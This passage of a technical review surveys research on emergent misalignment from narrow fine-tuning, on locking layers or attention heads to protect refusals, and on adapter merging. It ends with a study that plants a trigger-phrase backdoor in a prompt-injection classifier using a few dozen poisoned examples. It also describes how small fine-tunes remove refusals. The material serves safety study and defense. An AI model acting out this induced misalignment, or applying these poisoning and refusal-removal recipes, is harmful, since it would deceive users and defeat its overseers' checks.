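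Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model, at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. Loss on new insecure-code examples fell steadily as rank rose, so the larger adapters learned the task better. On average, misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

This is weak evidence, as Cundy acknowledges. The rate of misaligned answers was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, where limited capacity should no longer matter. Models that had learned the task better also answered in code more often, and the judge tended to mark those answers as incoherent, which excluded them from the count. Above rank 192, Cundy had to compress the weights to four bits each to fit the model into memory,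 which could also have affected the results.

Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose version of the same model on the insecure code once at each of four ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Answers in code explain only part of the decline, because the rate among coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

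They then repeated the rank 1 and rank 64 runs at two other learning rates. The table lists these runs by how well the adapter fitted the training data at the end of training.

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 8.1% |
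| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 1.7% |

Misalignment rises and then falls as the fit improves, which resembles Cundy's peak. At the lowest learning rate, the rank-64 adapter caused more misalignment than the rank-1 adapter, which had learned nothing. How much an adapter has learned may therefore matter as much as its rank. Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as a combined effect of rank and learning rate. A developer could not have predicted the safer setting from rank alone.

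The decline with rank did not appear in smaller models. In the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt also made the most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the base model and the chat model, each on 6,000 insecure-code examples. They trained a control on secure answers to the same requests. Both methods started from the same weights and used the same data, prompt template, batch size and number of steps. LoRA had rank 32 and covered every linear layer.

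The table shows the percentage of all answers to the eight standard questions that were both coherent and misaligned. The code results pool four training runs. The medical results each come from one run, except for full fine-tuning of the chat model on bad advice, which is an average of three runs.

| Training data | Chat model, LoRA | Chat model, full fine-tuning | Pretrained model, LoRA | Pretrained model, full fine-tuning |
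|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Secure code | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| Good medical advice | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Training on insecure code caused clear misalignment only with LoRA, while training on bad medical advice caused a great deal of misalignment with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore kept the harm narrow only for insecure code.

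Two checks support the difference on insecure code. The main LoRA runs used different training software and half the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so the researchers repeated LoRA with the same software, optimizer and learning rate. The chat model still gave misaligned answers 3.5% of the time after LoRA, against 0.1% after full fine-tuning. In a single comparison on the Coder model, 1 of 160 answers was misaligned after full fine-tuning, against 16 of 400 after LoRA.

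The size of the difference is less certain. In five LoRA runs on the chat model, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 5.5%, so a single run could have given a very different estimate. The fully fine-tuned models also answered the everyday questions mostly in code. In one main run, 702 of 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose, which left few chances to observe misalignment.

Full fine-tuning looked somewhat worse at a lower learning rate. At 0.000003, 6 of the model's 196 coherent prose answers were misaligned (3.1%), compared with 6.1% for the matching LoRA run. That gap is about twofold instead of tenfold, although six answers are too few for a precise estimate. A separate check was more favorable to full fine-tuning. When the researchers prompted a fully fine-tuned Coder model to reason step by step, the share of answers in prose rose from 26% to 88%, but only 2 of 114 coherent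 prose answers were misaligned.

### The distance-and-capacity account

Drake and Eberstadt use two variables, distance and capacity, to explain the table. Distance is how far the natural way of fitting the data is from general misbehavior. Capacity is how freely the training method can build a task-specific solution.

A model that gives harmful medical advice needs little change to misbehave more generally, for example by giving harmful advice about money, so training on bad medical advice produces broad harm with both full fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Insecure code is less similar to general misbehavior because most of each answer is ordinary programming. Full fine-tuning has the capacity to learn the security holes directly, but LoRA fits the data better by strengthening a malicious character that can produce them. A later run confirmed this account's prediction that LoRA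 would also produce broad harm from bad medical advice.

Among other explanations, the researchers tested whether more openly harmful data causes more misalignment. They had four datasets rated separately for harmfulness and fully fine-tuned the model on each. They also measured how sensitive each finished model's training loss was to a push along the misaligned direction, a pattern of activations that goes with misaligned answers.

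| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned answers | Response of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

Open harmfulness does not explain the results, because the most openly harmful dataset caused less misalignment than either of the other kinds of advice. The response of the loss puts all four datasets in the right order, but chance alone would do so one time in 24. The researchers also measured this response after training, when a misaligned model should already depend more on the misaligned direction, so the measurement may reflect the outcome without explaining it. Their direct measure of distance barely separated medical advice from code.

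Full fine-tuning might also have avoided broad harm because it changed the weights more. To check, the researchers added a penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², on the distance between the new weights θ and the original weights θ₀. Misalignment stayed at or below 1.1%. But the penalty also reduced the share of coherent code that was insecure from 9.9% to 1.1% at the weakest setting and to zero at the others, so these models had hardly learned the task. The test therefore shows little more than that smaller changes do not create broad harm.

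Checkpoints saved during training give better evidence. The share of the fully fine-tuned model's answers that counted as misaligned never exceeded 0.75%, even early on, when most of its answers were still prose. The model therefore does not seem to have learned the bad character first and lost it later.

The evidence for this account comes from one model family. Drake and Eberstadt tried LoRA on Gemma-2-27B. Training on insecure code produced 1.7% misaligned answers, compared with 0.5% in the control, and this difference is too small to compare methods. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, but it is unclear from the published work whether that training changed every parameter.

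### Is there one misaligned direction?

The shortcut explanation assumes that the model already contains something for training to strengthen. Drake and Eberstadt looked for it by averaging activations over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones. They then injected the resulting direction into a second model that shared only pretraining with the first. Over three runs, 2.8% of the answers became misaligned, against about 1.1% with a random direction of the same strength. In a model already trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had no such effect.

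The direction therefore causes only part of the misalignment. The evidence that LoRA moves activations toward it and full fine-tuning moves them away is also mixed. On the answers used to find the direction, LoRA's change in activations had a cosine similarity of +0.11 with it, and full fine-tuning's had −0.10. On a separate set of texts, the figures for the chat model were −0.04 and −0.21. LoRA's change was closer to the misaligned direction in both tests, but only in the first did LoRA move toward it and full fine-tuning away from it. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked activations along seven safety-related traits in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.91. The main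 direction of movement also stayed nearly the same across LoRA ranks from 4 to 128.

Different datasets also produce different directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared these directions in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, and −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

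This is a warning for developers who plan to block a known harmful direction without knowing what is wrong with their data. Even if they choose the right direction, the intervention can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the misaligned direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then stopped pushing, misalignment rose from 19% to 28%. In a 7-billion-parameter model it rose from 24% to 50%. Training had probably compensated for the push by moving further toward misalignment. Concept ablation does not allow this compensation, and it worked much better during LoRA training on insecure code. It lowered misalignment from 4.8% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction left it at 4.4%.

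Li and colleagues also found that harm declines with distance from the training data. They took 822 real user prompts and measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the harmful training prompts. After harmful training, models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before training. Drake and Eberstadt's distance is a different one, between the training task and general misbehavior, but both findings suggest that how far harm spreads depends heavily on the data.

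Li and colleagues rewrote the same harmful content as either advice or code, and the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. The format may therefore explain some of the difference in misalignment between insecure code and bad medical advice.

### How robust the effect is

Rao and colleagues asked whether emergent misalignment is as orderly as earlier work suggests. They trained their model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and in the reverse order. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to restore alignment, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

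The misalignment still appeared under this check, but there was less support for the idea that it has a clear internal signature. Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in the direction of a rank-1 adapter's weights during training. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn in the first round of bad advice but not in later rounds, even though behavior changed again. A developer who watched for that turn could miss the harm. Reports that a few good examples quickly repair a model also need a check on answer length.

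The choice of model can matter more than anything a developer is likely to gain by adjusting the rank. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets with the same rank-32 LoRA settings and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination. They scored each change as

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of misbehavior. An increase from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, because it uses up a quarter of the remaining room. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost general ability, which may explain part of its score.

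The result for Qwen3.8-27B could be due to where the adapters were placed. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and in the other 48 the adapters did not change the part that combines information across words. Domingues and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If they are right, two adapters of equal rank can differ greatly in how much harm they can learn.

Their benchmark also casts doubt on very low rates from the eight standard questions. Across the models, training on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised the average discrimination score by 0.18. The 0.3% that Drake and Eberstadt measured after full fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out broad changes that the questions miss.

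### What a developer can rely on

Freezing the base weights keeps the original model recoverable, but neither freezing nor a low rank keeps the harm narrow. Full fine-tuning is no safer in general, because it spread harm from bad medical advice almost as much as LoRA did. Its benefit appeared with one kind of data in one model family, which is not enough to justify losing the ability to detach an adapter.

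These experiments also measure harmful answers to harmless questions, rather than refusal of harmful requests. When Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests, the models were not much more willing to help than before. That willingness is the more direct concern with contaminated safety data, and Hsu and colleagues had already shown that training small adapters on an all-harmful dataset can easily remove refusals.

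In the illustrative case, the 50 answers about forged prescriptions are openly harmful, so on the distance-and-capacity account the harm could spread to other subjects at any rank. The 950 refusals on other subjects should do more to contain it than a change of rank would, because with them in the data, a model that is harmful only about forged prescriptions fits better than one that is harmful in general. A small adapter might be worse than full fine-tuning for subtler errors, such as code with hidden flaws. The developer should choose a rank that learns the refusals well, keep the adapter separate, and test the result on other subjects.

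An experiment could settle the question by training three model families on the same data with LoRA at six ranks from 1 to 1,024, LoRA at full rank, and full fine-tuning. It should include a family outside Qwen in which LoRA clearly causes misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest Llama-3 and say they would run this experiment next. The first round should use four datasets, made up of insecure code, bad advice, and a matched clean version of each. Five runs for each combination of family, dataset and the eight training settings would take 480 training runs. A second round should mix the bad examples into correct ones.

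The researchers would need to compare models that have learned the training task equally well, which means adjusting the learning rate for each rank. They should also test refusals and a wider range of behavior than the eight questions cover. If spread falls as rank rises under those conditions, small adapters do push models toward the shortcut. If spread stays the same, the earlier differences probably came from how much each adapter had learned. Full-rank LoRA can represent any change to a matrix, so a remaining gap between it and full fine-tuning would point to how LoRA trains rather than to limited capacity.

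## Can locking layers or attention heads protect safety?

Training fewer parameters does not reliably keep harm narrow, but the choice of parameters could still matter. Several studies have traced refusal to particular parts of a model, such as a band of middle layers, a few percent of its neurons or a single attention head. A developer might protect refusal by locking those parts during fine-tuning.

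Gradient routing masks updates according to each example's label. Locking is simpler because it blocks all updates to the chosen parameters, so the developer doesn't have to find the bad examples.

### Why refusal looks easy to protect

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared two versions of the same model, one trained on demonstrations and one trained with DPO. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the DPO version into the other recovered more than 90% of the DPO version's safety performance. Those neurons made up 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons, spread across the layers in the same way, did significantly worse.

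Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head determines how much a word draws on the words before it. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled one head at a time by making it give equal weight to every word so far. For each harmful request, they looked for the head whose removal most changed the model's probabilities for the next word, then let the model answer without it.

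Removing a single attention head, which held about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 4% to 64%. For Vicuna-7B, the share rose from 27% to 55%. The most important head could differ between requests, but a version of the method that chose one head for a whole set of requests reached 72%.

These experiments show that refusal fails when certain layers or heads are damaged. They don't show that locking those parts would preserve refusal, because fine-tuning could still disable it by changing other parts of the model.

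### Locking layers and neurons

The best-known method for locking layers comes from Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They found a small band of middle layers that is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. To find its edges, they scaled the parameters of candidate layers up or down and measured how often the model refused harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the band runs from layer 6 to layer 12 (counting from zero).

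Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning locks certain layers by setting their gradients to zero and trains all the others. It reportedly preserved much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning did, without hurting performance on the new task, and needed less computation.

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University lock individual neurons instead. They argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to make a yes-or-no choice at the start of its answer, so a small number of neurons may be enough to control that choice. According to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, locking these neurons let a model keep its safety behavior while it adapted to a new field.

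Li and Kim also tried the reverse, training safety into neurons that the model hardly used. This reduced the damage that safety training does to general ability. If the safety data is contaminated, this method might keep bad examples from harming the model's other skills, but they could still corrupt the refusals trained into those neurons.

Earlier work was less encouraging. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) locked different shares of a model's safety-critical neurons and fine-tuned the rest of the model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Locking preserved refusal only when it covered more than half of those neurons and training used just 10 examples. Training may have created new pathways around the locked neurons, which is easy when so few are locked.

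*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better result from protecting individual safety-critical weights, which kept the loss of safety within 1% after 1,000 steps of instruction tuning. The two studies selected parameters in different ways, which may explain why their results differ. Both concern ordinary fine-tuning, without added examples that directly teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

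### The six-model test

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested layer locks on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which initially refused 91% to 100% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, using rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention layers.

To decide which layers to lock, the researchers first trained each model with no layers locked and looked for the damage. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced all the damaged model's activations with the original's. This cancels the effect of every change up to that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement did almost nothing at layer 12 but restored most refusals at layer 15. Based on the combined results of several training runs, the researchers locked layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training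 with adapters only in the layers above.

The lock failed on every model. Refusal ended between 0% and 3%, about the same as without it.

Locking more than half the layers could weaken harmful training just by leaving fewer parameters to change. To test whether the location of the locked layers also matters, Lee and colleagues ran a control that locked the same number of layers at the top of the model. Refusal rates stayed near zero in the control too, but Llama Guard, another model, classified a different share of the answers as unsafe. The table shows the range over three training runs.

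| Model | Layers locked | Unsafe answers, no lock | Lower layers locked | Upper layers locked (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

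Locking the lower layers reduced unsafe answers on all six models, though most answers from five of them were still unsafe. The control had little effect on most models, so where the lock is placed matters somewhat. The refusal rate does not reflect this reduction because it counts only answers that contain a standard refusal phrase. With the lower layers locked, 30% of answers were safe but contained no such phrase, compared with 7% without a lock. For example, when asked to teach cyberbullying, one model replied that it is best to be respectful and kind.

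Lee and colleagues also tested the bands of layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four models, using full fine-tuning as in the original method. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, and the published band did not clearly beat an equally wide band higher up in any model. The earlier study used backdoor data and ordinary instructions rather than plain harmful answers, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

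### Where the damage moved

The researchers then repeated the activation test on Llama-3.1-8B with locks of different heights. The right-hand column gives the first tested layer at which the original activations restored at least half of the refusals that could be restored.

| Locked layers | Layer that restored refusal, in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
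| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or higher |
| 0–27 | 30 or higher in all three |

Locking Llama's lowest six layers changed nothing, because the layers that training had used before were still trainable. When the lock covered those layers, the damage moved up by more than ten layers. In the other five models, the damage also moved above the lock, usually by two to four layers. As more of Llama's layers were locked, the total weight change fell to 55% of its value without a lock, while the average change to each matrix that was still trainable rose to 157%.

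Accidental contamination can bypass the lock just as a deliberate attack can, because training lowers the loss by changing whichever parameters remain unlocked.

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests by changing only the layers after the locked ones. Suppose the locked layers produce a signal h, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise. A later layer computes 3h − 1, and the model refuses if the result is positive. A harmful request scores 2, so the model refuses it. If training lowers the 3 to 0.5, the same request scores −0.5 and the model complies, although h is still 1.

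Something similar seems to happen in real models. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on each original model's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to the damaged model. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.995, so the damaged models still held much of the information for recognizing harm. Most of it probably comes from pretraining, because base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. Protecting the layers that recognize harm therefore does not protect the decision to refuse.

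The finding also matters for a developer who adds a classifier head and later fine-tunes the model underneath it. In 49 of 72 tests, the damaged models' scores had shifted so far that the probe's original threshold was right at most 60% of the time. A head that reads frozen base weights avoids this problem.

Locking nearly every layer helped only some models. With just the top layer open to training, refusal still fell to 13% or less on Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. The two OLMo models kept refusing much more often, and the 13-billion-parameter version refused 90% to 96% of requests and gave no unsafe answers. But training only the bottom four layers was enough to break refusal on all six models, so locking a middle band of layers leaves refusal vulnerable to training in the layers below it as well as those above.

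### When a layer lock helps

The results were much better with fewer harmful examples. The table shows refusal rates at doses where training without a lock removed most refusals.

| Model | Harmful examples | No lock | Lower layers locked | Upper layers locked (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
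| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

Locking the lower layers preserved nearly all refusals on Llama and OLMo-2-7B, and the control shows that most of the benefit came from the location of the locked layers. On Yi, the control worked almost as well, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of location. OLMo-2-13B is not included because 5 or 10 harmful examples did not break its refusals even without locking.

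The safe dose also differs between models, so a developer cannot apply one model's limit to another. Llama's lock still worked at 10 examples but had failed by 25, a dose at which OLMo-2-7B's lock was still working well.

Harmful examples rarely arrive alone, so Lee and colleagues also mixed them with ordinary instructions. Each training set for Llama-3.1-8B had 100 examples.

| Harmful share | Refusal, no lock | Refusal, lower layers locked | Refusal, control | Unsafe answers, lower layers locked |
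|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 64–86% |

When 5% of the training data was harmful answers, the lock preserved most refusals and the model still learned the ordinary task. Its error on new task examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, only slightly worse than without a lock (1.44 to 1.53). At 15%, the model had mostly stopped refusing. Lee and colleagues conclude that a lock can protect a customer whose data accidentally includes a few percent harmful answers, but can't stop someone who can choose the percentage. The mixture test covers only one model and one source of harmful answers.

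### Shielding attention heads

"Masked attention" can mean two different things in this field. Some methods shield chosen attention heads from training or steer what those heads learn. Others limit which tokens an adapter can affect.

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), which scores each attention head before safety training. The score reflects how strongly the updates from safety data conflict with those that serve general ability, and how sensitive the model's abilities are to changes in that head. Training then skips the heads with the highest scores. Cai and colleagues found that a small group of these heads caused most of the loss in general ability, and that skipping them greatly reduced the loss without making the model less safe.

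Unlike a safety lock, which protects the parts of a model that matter most for refusal, CAST locks the heads that matter most for its other abilities. It might therefore stop a bad safety example from damaging the model's mathematical ability. However, the unlocked heads can still learn to comply with harmful requests, and the published findings are about ordinary safety training, not contaminated data.

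Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, leave every head open but penalize a pattern they associate with harm. Attention heads often put a great deal of weight on one token, usually the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. For each head h, the method measures the average weight α on the sink, once for harmful answers and once for refusals, and takes the difference:

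d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

The training loss gains a penalty equal to λ times the average of max(0, d_h) over all heads, where λ sets the penalty's strength. A head that puts 0.7 of its attention on the sink for harmful answers and 0.6 for refusals contributes 0.1, while a head with 0.5 and 0.6 contributes nothing. The developer needs trusted examples of both harmful answers and refusals, which public datasets can supply.

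Unlike CAST, this method was tested on contaminated data, using training sets of 1,000 examples, the same size as in the forged-prescription case. The researchers mixed harmful answers with ordinary tasks such as classifying news and solving math problems. With ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score (the percentage of answers judged unsafe) rose from 15.1 on clean data to 21.0 with 5% harmful data and 27.6 with 10%. *Surgery* reports average reductions in the harmful score of 5.46% to 11.42% compared with six other defenses that act during fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on the tasks.

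The explanation for these gains is less certain than the gains. With one of the rival defenses, raising the harmful share from zero to 50% increased the number of heads with a positive d_h only from 553 to 580. The researchers also switched heads off to test whether those with a positive d_h cause harm. They conclude that these heads do, but one passage in the paper describes the opposite result. The penalty may still work even if this account of the heads is wrong. It also changes the training objective without locking anything, so its success is at least as much evidence for the skeptics of architecture as for locks.

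### Adapters that wait for an activation token

Each attention layer in a language model computes and stores a key and a value for every token. The keys help determine how much later tokens attend to each earlier token, and the values supply the information passed on. An ordinary LoRA adapter on these layers changes the keys and values for the whole text, so switching it on mid-conversation requires reprocessing the conversation.

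An activation-token adapter stays off until a special token appears. For the token at position t, with input x_t, the key is

W_K x_t before the activation token, and (W_K + ΔW_K) x_t from that token onward

The same rule applies to the values and to the queries, which are compared with the keys. Before the activation token, all computation is identical to the base model's, so the adapter can reuse the stored keys and values. This saves time when one model switches between several adapters.

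The design guarantees that a contaminated adapter can affect only the text after the activation token. Without the token, the output is the same as the base model's. The developer's software controls when the token is inserted and should remove any copies that users type.

After the token, the adapter cannot change the stored values, but it can still do a great deal of harm by changing the attention weights. Suppose a new token attends to two earlier tokens, whose stored values are +1, which favors refusing, and −1, which favors complying. With attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.6 and the model refuses. If the adapter changes the query so that the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is −0.6 and the model complies.

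The attention-head experiments suggest this danger is real. Zhou, Yu and colleagues found that flattening a head's attention weights damaged refusal more than shrinking the values it passed on, although they changed the head throughout the text, not only after a certain token.

No one seems to have tested activation-token adapters with contaminated safety data. They are probably safest as a checker that reads a finished conversation and gives a verdict. Bad training examples could then make the verdict wrong but could not change the answers the base model had already written.

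### Fifty bad examples behind a lock

The forged-prescription dataset is 5% contaminated, the same proportion as the mixture in which the layer lock worked. But it contains 50 harmful examples, while that mixture contained only five. The table compares the two datasets, assuming three passes through the data, as in the tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training set | Harmful examples | Harmful share | Harmful examples seen over three passes | Refusal with lower layers locked |
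|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples alone | 5 | 100% | 15 | 91–96% |
| 5 among 100 | 5 | 5% | 15 | 74–92% |
| 15 among 100 | 15 | 15% | 45 | 8–14% |
| 35 among 100 | 35 | 35% | 105 | 0–4% |
| 100 harmful examples alone | 100 | 100% | 300 | 0–1% |
| Forged-prescription case | 50 | 5% | 150 | Not tested |

The number of harmful examples seems to matter more than their share. With some layers locked, five harmful examples alone did little damage, and adding 95 ordinary examples, which cut the harmful share to 5%, did not reduce it. Each harmful example trains the open layers further toward compliance, and ordinary tasks do little to reverse this. The lock would therefore probably fail if the other 950 examples were ordinary tasks.

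In this case, however, the other 950 examples are refusals, and they train the same open layers in the opposite direction. As in Hsu and colleagues' test with added safety examples, they would probably keep the model refusing requests about arson, with or without the lock. But every example about forged prescriptions trains the model to comply, and the open layers can learn this as an exception.

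Locking the lower layers does not help if the 1,000 examples are a raw pretrained model's first safety training, because those layers have not yet learned any refusal behavior to protect. It also offers no clear defense against an odd trigger phrase planted in the 50 requests. Li, Yao and colleagues reported good results with backdoor data, but later layers can still detect the phrase from the activations they receive, and Lee and colleagues did not test triggers.

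A lock is still easy to try on a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. The developer only has to leave the adapter out of the lower layers, and detaching the adapter still restores the original model. The developer should train once with the lock and once without, then compare refusals on subjects that the bad examples do not cover.

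## What harm survives when adapters are removed, merged or trained further?

If a developer learns that some safety data was bad while the adapter trained on it is still a separate file, they can delete the file. If the adapter has already been merged into the model's weights, the usual remedy is further training on clean data. This tends to remove the harm that ordinary tests can detect but leave some of the harm that appears only when a trigger is present.

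### Deleting a separate adapter

Deleting an adapter trained on frozen base weights also removes any backdoor in it, even if nobody knows the trigger.

The guarantee doesn't cover anything else trained while the adapter was attached. Suppose a developer trains a second adapter on top of the contaminated one, then deletes the contaminated one. This leaves W + Δ₂, where Δ₂ was trained in a model that already misbehaved. That can help the developer, as it does with a temporary harmful adapter, but Δ₂ may also have learned some of the harm from the same data.

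Deleting the adapter also doesn't fix other models. If the contaminated model wrote or scored training data for a second model, the second model may have picked up the behavior. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to pass on a habit of answering in German, so a developer may not be able to spot the problem by reading the data.

### What ends at merging

Merging adds the adapter's update to the frozen matrix, W′ = W + (α/r)BA, so the model no longer computes the adapter separately. Apart from small rounding differences, the model's answers stay the same, including the harmful ones, but merging changes what the developer can still undo.

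| What the developer wants | Separate adapter | Merged adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the original weights | Detach the adapter | Restore a backup, or subtract a saved copy of the adapter |
| Remove one of several adapters | Delete one file | Subtract a saved copy of that adapter |
| Switch the adapter on only for some inputs | Use a gate or an activation token | Not possible, because the merged weights apply to every input |
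| Protect the base weights from later training | Keep them frozen | Not possible for W alone, because later training changes W′ as a whole |

Without saved copies, nobody can work out what each adapter contributed. If two adapters together changed a pair of weights by (5, 1), their separate changes could have been (3, 0) and (2, 1), or (4, −1) and (1, 2).

Saved copies become less useful once a merged model is trained further. If that training adds a change D, subtracting the adapter leaves W + D, where W is the original weights and D was learned with the contaminated adapter in place. A developer who wants the speed of a merged model should therefore keep the original weights and every adapter file, and restart from them if a problem turns up.

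### Losing refusals by adding adapters

Adapters that are safe alone can be unsafe when combined. Suppose a model's score for refusing a harmful request is 1.0 higher than its score for complying, and each of two adapters cuts that lead by 0.6. With either adapter alone, the lead is 0.4 and the model refuses, but with both, the lead is −0.2 and the model complies. Testing each adapter separately would miss this. Real adapters interact less predictably, as in the GRAM experiments, where adding four LoRA adapters together made predictions worse in every subject.

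*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that backdoors can also spread through adapters that people share and reuse.

A single adapter can determine how safe a merged model is. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for professional subjects such as medicine and law on seven base models. With these adapters, 69.8% of harmful requests succeeded. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the same training data, 1.4% succeeded.

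The starting models were only pretrained and had no refusal behavior to lose, so the gap reflects missing safety training rather than damage. It was also measured on single adapters, not combinations. For developers, the result is mainly a warning that training an adapter on harmless specialist data does not by itself make a model safer.

Arazzi and colleagues also compared each unsafe adapter with its safe counterpart. The change that would make a medical adapter safe had almost no directional similarity to the change for a legal adapter. This is a problem for methods such as Safe LoRA, which apply the same projection to every adapter. Arazzi and colleagues instead propose NeWTral, a network that predicts a separate correction for each adapter. It cut attack success from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the expert knowledge, but it first needs training on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters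 for each base model.

### How few examples plant a backdoor

Even a small adapter can hold a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained rank-16 adapters that turned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a safety classifier for flagging prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an AI system's instructions. The poisoned examples taught the classifier to label an injection harmless whenever a certain phrase came first. The phrase cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

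Adding 15 poisoned examples to the 546 clean training examples made the trigger work 31% of the time, averaged over three runs. It worked 56% of the time with 19 poisoned examples and 92% of the time with 23, which is about 4% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 95% throughout, so a standard test would have shown nothing wrong.

A larger model, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen, needed fewer poisoned examples. With only five, less than 1% of the data, the trigger worked 58% of the time. A lower adapter rank gave the small model some protection. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, with no difference in ordinary accuracy. A few more poisoned examples would probably remove that protection.

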